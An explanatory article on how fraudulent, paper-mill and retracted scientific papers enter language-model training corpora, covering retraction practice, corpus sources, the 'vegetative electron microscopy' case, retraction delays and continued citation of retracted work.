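# Fraudulent and retracted science in AI training data

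## Retraction, research fraud and how language models learn from papers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text that include scientific papers. Some of these papers are unsound because their authors invented the data, bought the manuscript from a business that writes them to order, or made a mistake that overturns the result. Journals retract many such papers after the problem is discovered, but a model that has already learned from one can keep repeating its findings.

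Anyone who wants to prevent language models from repeating false claims from retracted papers has to distinguish three questions: whether a journal retracted the paper, whether the paper's claim is false, and whether a model repeats the claim because of that paper. A model may repeat a retracted finding that happens to be true, or a false one that it learned from a newspaper.

### What a retraction is

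A retraction is a journal's formal statement that readers should no longer rely on a paper it has published. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, provides the usual definition, which covers papers so flawed that their "findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon", whether because of misconduct or an honest mistake. The American standards body NISO adopts this definition in *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), which recommends how publishers should label withdrawn work.

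The journal's editor or publisher issues the retraction as a separate document called a retraction notice. According to *Scientific Misconduct*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, the paper's authors should ideally sign the notice, but an editor may act alone if they refuse.

COPE revised its grounds for retraction in 2025. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, they include unreliable findings, fabrication, plagiarism, duplicate publication, copyright infringement, unethical research and unverifiable authorship. A paper can be retracted on several of these grounds even if its findings are correct. A literature review can also be retracted if its conclusions rest on papers that journals have since corrected or retracted.

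Journals have other notices at their disposal. The table sets out how they differ under the NISO recommendations and ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control*.

| Notice | When a journal uses it | What should remain online |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | An error leaves the paper's conclusions standing | A corrected version, with a notice listing the changes |
| Expression of concern | Doubts are serious and credible, but the evidence does not yet settle them | The full paper with a link to the notice, usually with its title unchanged and no watermark |
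| Retraction | The findings are unreliable, or misconduct is clear | The full paper, with "RETRACTED:" before the title, a watermark and a link to the notice |
| Removal | Rare: a court orders it, or the text endangers someone's privacy, rights or health | The title, authors and other catalogue data, without the abstract or body |

An expression of concern is a journal's warning that a paper may be unreliable, issued before a retraction or instead of one. COPE recommends it when an investigation is likely to take several months, according to *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* from Retraction Watch, a news site that follows retractions and keeps a database of them. Some of these warnings stay in place permanently because nobody can resolve the doubt.

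One paper can receive several notices. In July 2024, *Nature* corrected a study of the economic damage from climate change in which some rows of data gave decimals instead of percentage points (Retraction Watch, 2025). Two published critiques followed, and the authors revised their data and method. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, so the authors retracted the paper in December 2025 and planned to submit a new version, according to *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), an announcement from their institute, PIK, in Potsdam.

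Retraction seldom removes a paper's text from public view. ICMJE wants retracted articles to stay public, with a clear label on the abstract, the full text and the PDF. The publisher has to add that label, and it does not automatically appear on copies elsewhere, such as a preprint (a version the authors posted before peer review) or a manuscript in a university archive. NISO concedes that publishers may not always know where those copies are. A program that gathers text for a language model can therefore easily collect an unlabeled copy.

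### What paper mills sell

Much of the recent trouble comes from paper mills, businesses that produce fabricated or low-quality manuscripts or sell authorship of papers. Their customers are researchers who need publications. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), a post on the publisher MDPI's blog, describes a rise in retractions due to paper mills in 2025.

Buying co-authorship of a paper is not difficult. In 2026, Novaator, the science site of the Estonian broadcaster ERR, secured co-authorship of a paper ready for publication in 20 days, with a few WhatsApp messages and 800 US dollars, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology who studies retraction records, says in the article that such sales usually leave no clear trace in the published paper.

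A paper whose authorship was sold may contain real, careless or wholly invented data. COPE nonetheless treats paper-mill work as fraud and as grounds for retraction, because the journal was deceived about what it was publishing. In this broad sense, "fraudulent" covers deception about data, images, authors or peer reviewers. Many researchers use the word only for made-up or manipulated data, so a count of fraudulent papers can change considerably with the definition.

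### Retracted, fraudulent and false

In 2012 *The American Journal of Clinical Nutrition* published a trial of Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to supply vitamin A. Researchers led by Guangwen Tang of Tufts University fed the rice to children in China and found that a single bowl could supply more than half of a child's daily requirement of the vitamin. The publisher retracted the paper in 2015, after a judge denied Tang's request to block the retraction. Retraction Watch's *Golden rice paper pulled after judge rules for journal* (2015) reproduces the reasons: the researchers could not adequately document approval by a local ethics committee, could not show that all the parents or children had received the full consent form, and faced questions about the eligibility of two subjects. Tufts had already reviewed the study and found no evidence of falsified or fabricated data behind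 its main findings. NPR's *Golden Rice Study Violated Ethical Rules, Tufts Says* (2013) reported the university's view that the scientific conclusions remained valid. The retraction is therefore very weak evidence against the finding, although the university's review does not prove it.

In 2018 the American medical journal *JAMA* published a trial that reported the reverse of its true result. The trial tested a three-month support programme for people in hospital with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung disease, and reported that the programme reduced hospital admissions and emergency visits. According to the authors' explanation in FlowingData's *Study retracted after finding a mistaken recoding of the data* (2019), an analyst had swapped the two groups' labels when converting them from "1, 2" to "0, 1". The analyst ran checks, but their output did not show which group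 was which. In the corrected analysis, patients in the programme averaged 1.4 hospital and emergency visits for their lung disease over six months, against 0.7 for patients under usual care, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a service that summarises research for doctors.

The case involved no fraud. The authors reported the error themselves, and *JAMA* retracted the paper and published a corrected version. AJMC's *Journal Retracts, Republishes COPD Study After Authors Find Intervention Created Harm* records that the journal praised them for coming forward. There are now two papers on the same trial that share most of their details but reach opposite conclusions.

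Fabrication does not guarantee a false conclusion either. In December 2014 *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a doctoral student, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University. It reported that a brief doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser changed the minds of people who opposed same-sex marriage. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two other graduate students who wanted to run a similar study, examined LaCour's data and found irregularities. Green asked for a retraction, and *Science* retracted the study five months after publishing it.

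Broockman and Kalla then actually ran the experiment. According to The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people* (2016), 56 canvassers talked with 501 voters in South Florida, for about ten minutes each, about prejudice against transgender people. The conversations reduced that prejudice for at least three months. By 2025 the pair had carried out nine or ten replications in various forms, on subjects including immigration, Kalla told Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025). There is therefore good evidence, independent of LaCour's invented data, that such conversations can durably change attitudes. The Florida experiment did not support a narrower reading of his paper, that the canvasser has to belong to the group in question, since it made no difference there whether the canvasser was transgender.

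For those five months LaCour's paper was also an unflagged paper, meaning a fraudulent one that no journal has yet retracted or marked. Current examples are hard to give, because proof of fabrication tends to arrive with the retraction or shortly before it. Until then, outsiders can only suspect fraud. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* followed 243 papers on bleeding around the brain that had problems with their images. By July 2025 journals had retracted 19 and corrected 55. Faulty images can come from carelessness, so nobody can say how many of the rest are fraudulent. At the journal *Bioengineered*, where the publisher has been looking into suspected paper-mill activity, more than 1,000 articles received an "under investigation" label in 2025, and the journal retracted 119 papers in October 2026 alone, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered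 retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). Until such a label appears, readers have little basis for judging whether a paper is fraudulent.

Many papers are retracted for reasons other than fraud. In *Retractions Revisited*, Markowitz (2026) used language models to sort 16,663 retraction notices by their stated reasons and found 1,540 cases of fraud, about 9 per cent. He defined fraud narrowly, as invented or falsified data, manipulated images, or a finding of misconduct. The rest were honest errors, plagiarism, authorship disputes and the like, or notices too vague to classify. The true share of fraud is probably higher, because some notices state only that the journal has retracted the paper, and publishers sometimes need a university's consent before they can make a finding of misconduct public.

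A filter that deletes every retracted paper from a model's training data would remove the Golden Rice trial but keep fraudulent papers that no one has flagged. A test that counts any agreement with a retracted paper as an error would mark a model wrong for stating that a doorstep conversation can reduce prejudice, even though the best evidence supports that claim.

### How a model learns from a paper

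A language model learns from a body of text called its training corpus. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens and produces a probability for every token that could come next.

Training consists of comparing those probabilities with the token that does come next, over and over. The standard penalty for each guess is

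penalty = −ln(p),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The programme led to fewer hospital visits", and the model, having processed the words up to "led to", gives "fewer" a probability of 0.2. The penalty is −ln(0.2), or about 1.6. Had the probability been 0.5, the penalty would have been about 0.7. The training software works out in which direction a small change to each weight would lower the penalty, and makes those changes. Then it moves on to more text, for trillions of tokens in a large model.

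During training, a model learns grammar, style and many facts, since facts help to predict what comes next. But the penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. The sentence about fewer hospital visits changes the weights in the same way whether the trial's two groups were labelled correctly or swapped. A retraction notice on a separate web page does not affect that change, and even when the title includes "RETRACTED:", the model is still trained to predict the sentences below it.

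A language model does not store a list of the sources it learned from. Each training passage slightly changes many of the model's weights, and later passages change the same weights again, so nobody can read the separate contributions off the final weights. Models memorise some passages word for word, but without a record of which document they came from. When a chatbot without access to a search engine gives a reference, it generates it the same way as the rest of its answer, by predicting likely tokens. The reference may be correct, garbled or invented, and even a correct one does not show which texts the claim came from.

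This is why it is hard to tell whether a model's output came from a particular paper. NEJM Journal Watch had summarised the lung-disease trial before anyone found the swapped labels. A model could have learned the wrong result from that summary even if the *JAMA* paper was never in its training data.

### Weights, retrieval and the snapshot date

A model's knowledge in the weights is what it can state from training alone. Many chatbots add retrieval, which means that when a user asks a question, the system looks up documents and adds their text to the model's input before the model answers. The answer can then draw on a page published the same day. It can also take account of a retraction if the search finds a copy labelled as retracted and the label survives conversion to plain text. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, and the model may still rely on them when it answers.

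Every corpus has a snapshot date, the day on which its makers collected the text. A corpus from June 2019 could contain the lung-disease trial in its original form and the early summaries, but not the retraction, which came that October. A model trained on this corpus in 2020 would still learn that the programme kept patients out of hospital. A notice on a journal's website does not change the model's weights, which are stored numbers. The retraction can affect them only if somebody trains the model again, either from the beginning with a newer corpus or by continuing from the existing weights.

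A newer corpus will probably contain the notice and the corrected paper, but also the original and what other people wrote about it before the notice appeared. Nothing in ordinary training makes the notice override the other texts, so a newer corpus does not solve the problem by itself.

The first step is to estimate how many fraudulent and retracted papers enter a corpus, how long they circulate, and how much a model absorbs from them, including how this compares with the effect of deliberately planted false text. Tests on trained models then show whether the papers' findings appear in their answers. Developers can filter the corpus before the next round of training and track the status of papers so that retrieval systems don't present retracted papers as sound. Removing a claim from a trained model is a last resort for cases that these measures miss.

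## How fraudulent papers get into training data, and how many there are

Fraudulent papers look like other papers, so journals publish them and corpus builders collect them along with sound research. Most AI companies do not disclose what they train their models on, so the direct evidence comes from open corpora. One of the best documented is Dolma, about three trillion tokens of English text that the Allen Institute for AI and its partners assembled for research. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe its contents in *Dolma*.

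| Source | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 3,734 | 2,479 | 81% |
| Reddit posts | 377 | 89 | 2.9% |
| Scientific papers from Semantic Scholar | 38.8 | 70 | 2.3% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 6.2 | 4.3 | 0.1% |
| Computer code and old books | 210 | 417 | 14% |

### Getting past the journals

Some paper mills have reliable ways to get their manuscripts accepted by journals. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined who had accepted the papers in *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor of each article. They identified 45 editors with suspicious records, 0.25 per cent of the total. These editors had handled 1.3 per cent of the journal's articles but 30.2 per cent of those it later retracted.

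The same researchers followed an Indian business called ARDA, which guarantees publication in journals listed on its website. It had listed 188 journals since 2018, including one about HIV care that published an article on roasting hazelnuts. Of the 188, 106 were in Scopus, a database that vets journals before including them. When Scopus dropped a group of these journals, ARDA replaced them with others. A corpus builder who accepted only papers from vetted journals would therefore still collect some that a broker had placed.

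### Web crawls

Common Crawl is a small nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Its software favours sites that many other pages link to. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), Common Crawl deliberately leaves most curation to the people who use the data. Many of them rely on simple filters that remove pornography and leftover page elements such as menu items.

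A fraudulent paper passes Dolma's filters easily because none of them tests whether a statement is true. The filters keep pages in English, delete paragraphs that recur on many pages, apply rules about the form of the text, and remove hateful or sexual passages. A fluent fabrication meets the rules about form as well as a sound paper does.

The filters could remove a retraction warning and keep the paper. One rule deletes every paragraph that does not end in punctuation, and a title beginning with "RETRACTED:" seldom ends in a full stop. The software also deletes repeated text, which could include a standard retraction banner that appears on thousands of a publisher's pages. This is an inference from the rules, and Soldaini and colleagues did not measure how often it happens.

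### Open collections and preprints

Corpus builders can also take papers from collections made for researchers. Dolma's 38.8 million scientific documents come from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) matched these documents against Retraction Watch's database and found papers that journals retracted after Dolma was built. Checking for retractions while building the corpus would therefore have missed them.

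PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine, allows bulk downloads. For *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), Kousha and Thelwall downloaded more than 2.4 million open-access publications from it, dated 2021 to July 2025. Many leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, keep most of their articles out of this open-access set, so a corpus that relies on it will over-represent free-to-read journals that charge authors to publish.

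Hindawi, a publisher of such journals, used to offer all its articles as a single download. Its owner, Wiley, retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers over two years and closed 19 journals, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026). Wiley no longer provides the download, but Richardson and colleagues note that copies of the April 2024 version remain on two public sites. Those copies do not show retractions issued after that date.

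Preprint servers add a different kind of unsound text. On arXiv, authors can withdraw a paper, but earlier versions usually stay online. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) draws on a dataset of papers withdrawn by September 2024, with 6,018 classed as having critical errors, such as a wrong proof or a faulty analysis. Many authors commented only that the paper contained mistakes. Most of these withdrawals are admissions of honest error. They are separate from journal retractions, so a filter based on journals' notices would miss them.

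### Archives that publishers sell

Publishers also sell AI companies access to text that crawlers cannot reach. In May 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a non-exclusive agreement to give Microsoft access to "Advanced Learning content and data". Microsoft was to pay more than 10 million dollars for initial access, according to The Bookseller's *Academic authors shocked after Taylor & Francis sells access to their research*. Omnibus' *Academic publisher sells access to researchers' articles to Microsoft AI* reports that a second AI company, which Taylor & Francis would not name, soon signed a deal. Informa sold 75 million dollars of one-off data access in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Academic Publishers Sign AI Deals as US Cuts Research Grants* (2025).

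Some critics argue that publishers hand over their archives with the retracted papers still in them. Taylor & Francis's sale of data to Microsoft is well documented, and so is its purpose. The publisher told The Bookseller that the data would help to improve AI systems. It is less clear how many journal articles Microsoft received. Potter (2024), a lecturer in law, wrote in *An academic publisher has struck an AI data deal with Microsoft* only that the data "may include" books and journals. The Bookseller's *Taylor & Francis set to make £58m from AI in 2024* refers to "book data", while Times Higher Education's *Academic backlash as publisher lets Microsoft train AI on papers* (2024) describes a sale of academic publications in general.

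The claim about retracted papers is inferred from contracts and announcements that don't settle the question. The assurances that Times Higher Education reported are about citation and limits on word-for-word quotation. Another publisher, commenting on The Scholarly Kitchen's *Tracking the Licensing of Scholarly Content to LLMs* (2024), had asked whether a model would reproduce its text and figures, and was unsure how anyone could monitor the buyer's promise that it would not. Wiley licenses its content only for responsible and lawful use, according to *Responsible AI Isn't Optional*, a page from HighWire, which sells services to publishers. Such terms do not show whether a publisher removes retracted papers before delivery. It may do so routinely without mentioning it, or it may never have considered the question.

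A publisher could filter its own archive more easily than anyone else, since it issues the retractions and holds the records. But it can only remove papers it has already retracted. A buyer that received Hindawi's archive before the mass retractions would have thousands of unmarked suspect papers, unless the contract provided for updates. An opinion piece in Research Information, *Why scholarly publishing needs a neutral governance body for the AI age*, calls for a common standard to keep retracted papers out of training data. This suggests that publishers do not yet share one, though it is weak evidence about what any single publisher does.

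### Second-hand text

A retracted finding can also enter a corpus through other texts that repeat it. Review articles cite it, newspapers report it, Wikipedia editors summarise it and Reddit users argue about it. Reddit supplies more of Dolma's tokens than scientific papers do. Deleting the retracted paper does not remove these other texts, such as the early summary of the lung-disease trial, and many of them have no identifier that software could match with a retraction record. The available counts cover papers only, so they understate how much text repeats retracted findings.

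### Counting retractions

Retraction Watch's database records about 61,000 retraction notices from 2010 to 2025, according to Daily Baltic. Totals from the database vary with the date and with what people include. Richardson and colleagues found 47,387 retraction records in March 2024. Scancar and colleagues started from 64,457 records in June 2025, but some turned out to be corrections, expressions of concern or reinstated papers.

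Journals now retract about two papers per 1,000 each year, according to Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student who studies retraction records. He calls this rate a measure of "cleanup", because it depends on how many bad papers journals find and act on. Most retractions in 2023 came in batches of more than ten from the same journal on the same day, so a single investigation can noticeably raise the yearly rate.

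The retraction rate also changes with the age of the papers. Kousha and Thelwall counted 1,657 retracted papers from 2024 in Scopus, against about three million others, or roughly 0.5 per 1,000. Journals had had little time to investigate papers that recent. By the time of Richardson and colleagues' study, 702 of the 276,956 articles published in *PLOS ONE* since 2006 had been retracted, or 2.5 per 1,000.

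Differences between subjects are larger still. Richardson and colleagues compared six neighbouring areas of research on RNA, the molecule that carries out many of a gene's instructions. Journals corrected between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent of papers in each area, which suggests that readers scrutinised all six about equally. But journals retracted only about 0.1 per cent of papers on the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9, compared with around 4 per cent of those on microRNAs (very short RNA molecules) in cancer, the highest rate of the six. A model answering a question about microRNAs in cancer draws on a much less reliable literature than the overall average suggests.

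### Estimating what nobody has flagged

Richardson and colleagues merged experts' lists of suspected paper-mill papers to estimate how many such papers exist. The experts had compiled the lists by looking for shared images, wording and other similarities between papers. The merged list contained 32,786 suspected paper-mill papers. The researchers found 29,956 of them in OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, and journals had retracted 8,589 of those, or 28.7 per cent. Based on current trends, they expect journals to eventually retract only about a quarter of suspected paper-mill papers.

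They also fitted growth curves to the yearly counts and found that the number of suspected paper-mill papers doubled every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retracted papers and 15 years for all papers. These doubling times correspond to annual growth of about 59 per cent for suspected papers, 23 per cent for retracted papers and 5 per cent for all papers.

Better detection may explain part of this growth. If experts search harder each year, their lists will lengthen even if the mills' output stays the same. Richardson and colleagues accept that fraud may have been common long before anyone noticed. The lists also cover some subjects much better than others. Richardson (2025), in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, calls working out the exact size of the problem "a nigh-impossible task".

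His team nevertheless made a rough estimate. Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that their statistical model, which accurately predicted how fast suspicious papers came to light, put the true number at perhaps 100 times the number identified. Applied to the merged list, that ratio gives about 3.3 million papers. The model could still be wrong about how many papers remain undetected, because nobody can check that number. An earlier estimate, cited by Scancar and colleagues, is far lower, at more than 400,000 suspected papers over 20 years and about 3 per cent of the literature in biology and medicine.

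Scancar and colleagues trained a language model to tell 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers from the same number of presumably genuine ones by their titles and abstracts, then ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87 per cent. That is about 115 times the 2,270 papers in this collection that journals had retracted with paper mills as a stated reason.

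A flag means that a paper's wording resembles that of known paper-mill products. The researchers call it "a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct". Their margin of error, 9.83 to 9.90 per cent, covers only chance variation in the sample of papers and leaves out the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine papers, about half of all the flags would be false. Many of the genuine papers chosen for comparison came from elite journals or Nordic countries, so the classifier may have learned to recognise some features of ordinary, less polished papers along with those of paper mills. The researchers included papers from China and Taiwan to reduce this problem.

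### The share of a training corpus

A short calculation shows how these counts translate into training text:

share of corpus = (papers × fraction retracted × tokens per paper) ÷ tokens in the corpus

Suppose that a corpus of 6 trillion tokens contains 10 million scientific papers, each appearing once and averaging 8,000 tokens, and that two in every 1,000 of them have been retracted. All four numbers are assumptions. On these assumptions, the corpus contains 20,000 retracted papers, which make up 160 million tokens, or 0.0027 per cent of the total.

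Two of them can be checked against Dolma. Its scientific documents average only about 1,800 tokens, probably because many are just abstracts. At that length, the share falls to 0.0006 per cent. The retraction rate also looks too high for a collection as broad as Dolma's. At two per 1,000, its 38.8 million documents would include about 78,000 retracted papers, more than all the retractions that Retraction Watch lists from 2010 to 2025. The rate is from a recent year, and retractions were rarer when most older papers were published.

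Unflagged papers raise the total much more than these corrections lower it. The table keeps the original assumptions about length and corpus size, and changes only the fraction of suspect papers.

| Fraction of the 10 million papers | Suspect papers | Tokens | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per 1,000 (current yearly retraction rate) | 20,000 | 160 million | 0.0027% |
| 3% (estimate for biology and medicine) | 300,000 | 2.4 billion | 0.04% |
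| 9.87% (flagged cancer papers) | 987,000 | 7.9 billion | 0.13% |

The lower two rows apply rates from biomedicine to all of science, which probably overstates the problem in subjects such as mathematics. In HighWire's *Protecting Publisher Content in the Age of AI*, a speaker argues that some 41,000 retracted documents cannot be a large share of what models learn from. The calculation supports that for retracted papers, and the share is small even in the last row. But the share can be much higher within a narrow topic. If only thirty papers discuss a particular microRNA in stomach cancer and ten come from a paper mill, a third of the research literature on that question is suspect.

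### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Researchers can rarely tell when a particular error entered models' training data. One exception is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that appears in published papers. A model is unlikely to produce such an odd phrase without having learned it somewhere.

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) attributes the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two unrelated mistakes. Software used to digitise two papers from the 1950s read across the gap between two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. Decades later, the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. That was probably a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, since the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative"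 differ by a single dot.

The three researchers tested when the phrase entered models by giving successive models snippets of the original papers and looking at how each one continued the text. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 (2020) did so consistently. The researchers then compared what developers had disclosed about the training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. The dating is plausible but not certain, because GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 and larger models memorise more rare text. The phrase could have been in GPT-2's training data without the model learning it.

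The error also appeared in the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Developers train new models on new corpora, so these models probably learned the phrase from pages that were still online. Deleting every page that contains the phrase would be simple, but it would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

This is good evidence that an error can persist through several generations of models, but it doesn't show that fraud introduced the error. The 1950s papers were genuine, and a mistranslation can happen in an honest study. However, some papers containing the phrase are linked to paper mills. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes a 2022 paper that matched a Farsi advertisement for authorship on Telegram. Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review among other concerns. Elsevier first defended the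 phrase in one of its own papers as shorthand for electron microscopy of "vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

### Papers written with AI

Language models now help write the papers that later models learn from, which can create a loop. A researcher or a paper mill drafts a manuscript with a chatbot, which inserts a false statement it learned in training. A journal publishes the paper, a crawler copies it, and the next model learns the statement from one more source. An author who then asks that model about the subject may get the same statement, now with a published paper to cite for it.

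Many scientists use chatbots for writing. Kousha and Thelwall tracked 12 words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "intricate". The share of full texts in PubMed Central containing "underscore" or its variants rose from about 3 per cent in 2022 to nearly 30 per cent in 2025. These words are not enough to tell whether a chatbot wrote a passage, corrected its English or merely influenced the author's style.

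At least one of the 12 words appeared in the title or abstract of 15.8 per cent of the 2024 papers that journals later retracted, against 8.1 per cent of papers published that year generally. Kousha and Thelwall treat this as a hypothesis for further study and do not conclude that AI writing leads to retraction. Retractions are uncommon and have many causes, and researchers who use a chatbot to translate sound work are doing nothing wrong. The words appeared in 262 retracted papers and 245,741 published ones, so a corpus builder who used them as a sign of fraud would throw out hundreds of sound papers for every retracted one.

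Sokolov told Daily Baltic that computer-generated text is the most common reason given in retraction notices related to computer science and artificial intelligence, accounting for about a third of cases. At least some machine-written papers have therefore passed peer review and been available for crawlers to copy before journals withdrew them.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" may have passed from a paper into a model, then into new papers and back into training data, since it became more frequent in papers during the 2020s, after GPT-3 had learned it. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates suspect papers, suggested that an AI model had picked up the phrase from a badly scanned page and that other papers then copied the machine-written text. Mistranslation and ordinary copying could also explain the increase, and nobody has yet traced a fabricated research finding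 through all of these steps.

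## How long fraudulent papers stay in circulation

A fraudulent paper usually circulates for years before a journal retracts it. Until then, people who build corpora have no retraction notice to act on. Other researchers often go on citing the paper after it is retracted, and their articles can add more text that repeats the finding. Models already in use also keep what they learned until developers replace them with models trained on newer data. The length of these periods depends on when editors retract the paper, whether authors cite it again, and when AI developers collect new text.

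### From publication to retraction

*NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report on slow corrections, puts the typical delay between publication and retraction at about 2.4 years, based on the Retraction Watch database. The delay varies widely by publisher. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) measured it for 46,087 retractions between 1997 and early 2026. The table shows eight of the ten publishers.

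| Publisher | Retractions | Median delay (days) | Mean delay (days) | Middle half of delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 10,094 | 41 | 64 | 29 to 60 |
| ACM | 354 | 189 | 200 | all 189 |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 480 | 541 | 378 to 621 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 558 | 1,100 | 139 to 1,368 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 643 | 1,081 | 264 to 1,400 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 758 | 982 | 266 to 1,267 |
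| Wiley | 3,817 | 940 | 1,465 | 409 to 1,938 |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 1,568 | 1,825 | 512 to 2,865 |

Mass retractions distort these medians. ACM, a society for computer scientists, issued 347 of its 354 retractions in one quarter of 2021, when it withdrew the papers of two conferences. Its median of 189 days is the age of those papers when ACM withdrew them, and is a poor guide to how quickly ACM usually acts. Hindawi's delays cluster between one year and 20 months because the publisher retracted thousands of fairly recent papers in one sweep. A sweep through a journal's old issues would lengthen the median instead.

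Hindawi and IEEE, an engineering society whose retractions are almost all of conference papers, together account for 47 per cent of the retractions. The average of the ten publishers' mean delays, weighted by their numbers of retractions, is about 2.1 years. Without Hindawi and IEEE, it is 3.1 years, which is a better guide to how long a paper lasts when it isn't part of a bulk retraction from a journal or conference.

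Misconduct has tended to take longer to correct than honest error. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) cites two studies, from 2006 and 2011, in which journals took 28.4 to 39.6 months to retract papers for misconduct and 22.7 to 24.0 months for unintentional mistakes. One likely reason is that honest authors report their own errors, as in the lung-disease trial, while authors accused of fraud may dispute the charge. Both studies predate the mass retractions of paper-mill work, so their figures may not hold for fraud today.

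All these delays come from papers that journals have already retracted. If a journal retracts a 2024 paper in 2032, its eight-year delay will enter the statistics only then. So far, recent papers can contribute only short delays, which makes retraction look faster than it is.

Nobody knows how much of the delay passes before anyone notices a problem and how much during the journal's investigation, because journals seldom disclose when they first heard of the problem. In November 2026 a committee of the US National Academies recommended that they do so. According to 文, the committee wants editors to finish most reviews within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months, at least when the concerns are about a single paper. COPE asks only for a timely response in its guidelines. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* also recommends that journals publish interim notices while they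 investigate. These would warn corpus builders earlier, even if retractions came no sooner.

In 2021, the journal *Bioengineered* began investigating a spike in submissions and in requests to change authorship, according to Retraction Watch. It did not label articles "under investigation" until 2025, so some of them may have stayed online without a warning for about four years after the investigation began.

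### Citation after retraction

Retraction reduces citations to a paper but seldom ends them. *Retracted, but still cited* (Thornhill, 2026) matched the Retraction Watch database with OpenCitations, an open index of the references in scholarly works. The index contained 979,533 citations to retracted papers. Of those with a usable date, 323,756 (33.4 per cent) came after the retraction. Half of these appeared more than 614 days after it, and a quarter more than 1,541 days (about four years) after it.

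Most retracted papers receive only a few citations after retraction. Among those that receive any, the median is three. Andrew Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet*, which linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, is an extreme case. It has received 1,519 citations since its full retraction in February 2010, including 81 in 2024.

Some people who cite a retracted paper could not have known about the retraction. An article that comes out a month after a retraction was probably already with its publisher when the notice appeared. Researchers allow for this in different ways, and the choice changes the result considerably. In Thornhill's data, the share of citations that count as late is 45.0 per cent if the whole year of the retraction counts as "after", 28.1 per cent if counting starts the following January, and 18.7 per cent if it starts a year later still. Including papers that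 journals had only corrected or marked with an expression of concern would have raised the main count by 35.7 per cent. One such paper, a 2020 protocol for detecting the COVID-19 virus, would alone have added 6,379 citations.

*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined whether authors who cite a retracted paper mention its retraction. The study searched about two million open-access articles for sentences citing any of 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It found 13,252 such sentences in articles published after the year of retraction. Only 722 of them, or 5.4 per cent, acknowledged the retraction. In the rest, authors cited the papers much as they had before the retraction.

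The articles date from May 2019 or earlier, so the 5.4 per cent is a historical baseline. Thornhill's newer data cover how often researchers cite retracted papers, but not whether they mention the retraction. That frequency seems to have changed little, since late citations under the rule that starts counting the following January make up about 28 per cent of the total in both Hsiao and Schneider's 2020 data and Thornhill's.

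Authors mention a retraction more often when it is famous. Hsiao and Schneider cite a study of Wakefield's paper in which 38.2 per cent of citations acknowledged the retraction between 2005 and 2010, when it was at first only partial, and 71.7 per cent did between 2011 and 2018. In another study, of two retracted COVID-19 papers, the figure was 47.5 per cent. The overall rate therefore understates how often authors acknowledge well-known retractions, and is a better guide to the obscure papers that paper mills tend to produce.

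Citation counts for questioned papers depend on when the counting starts. In an October 2026 count, *The retraction ledger of a discredited science lab* (Piccin, 2026) followed 45 papers by Brian Wansink, a former Cornell University researcher on eating habits. They had 3,025 citations, 739 of them after the first public sign of trouble, which was sometimes a correction or a comment on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers. Journals have retracted only 17 of the 45, so the 739 are not all citations of retracted work.

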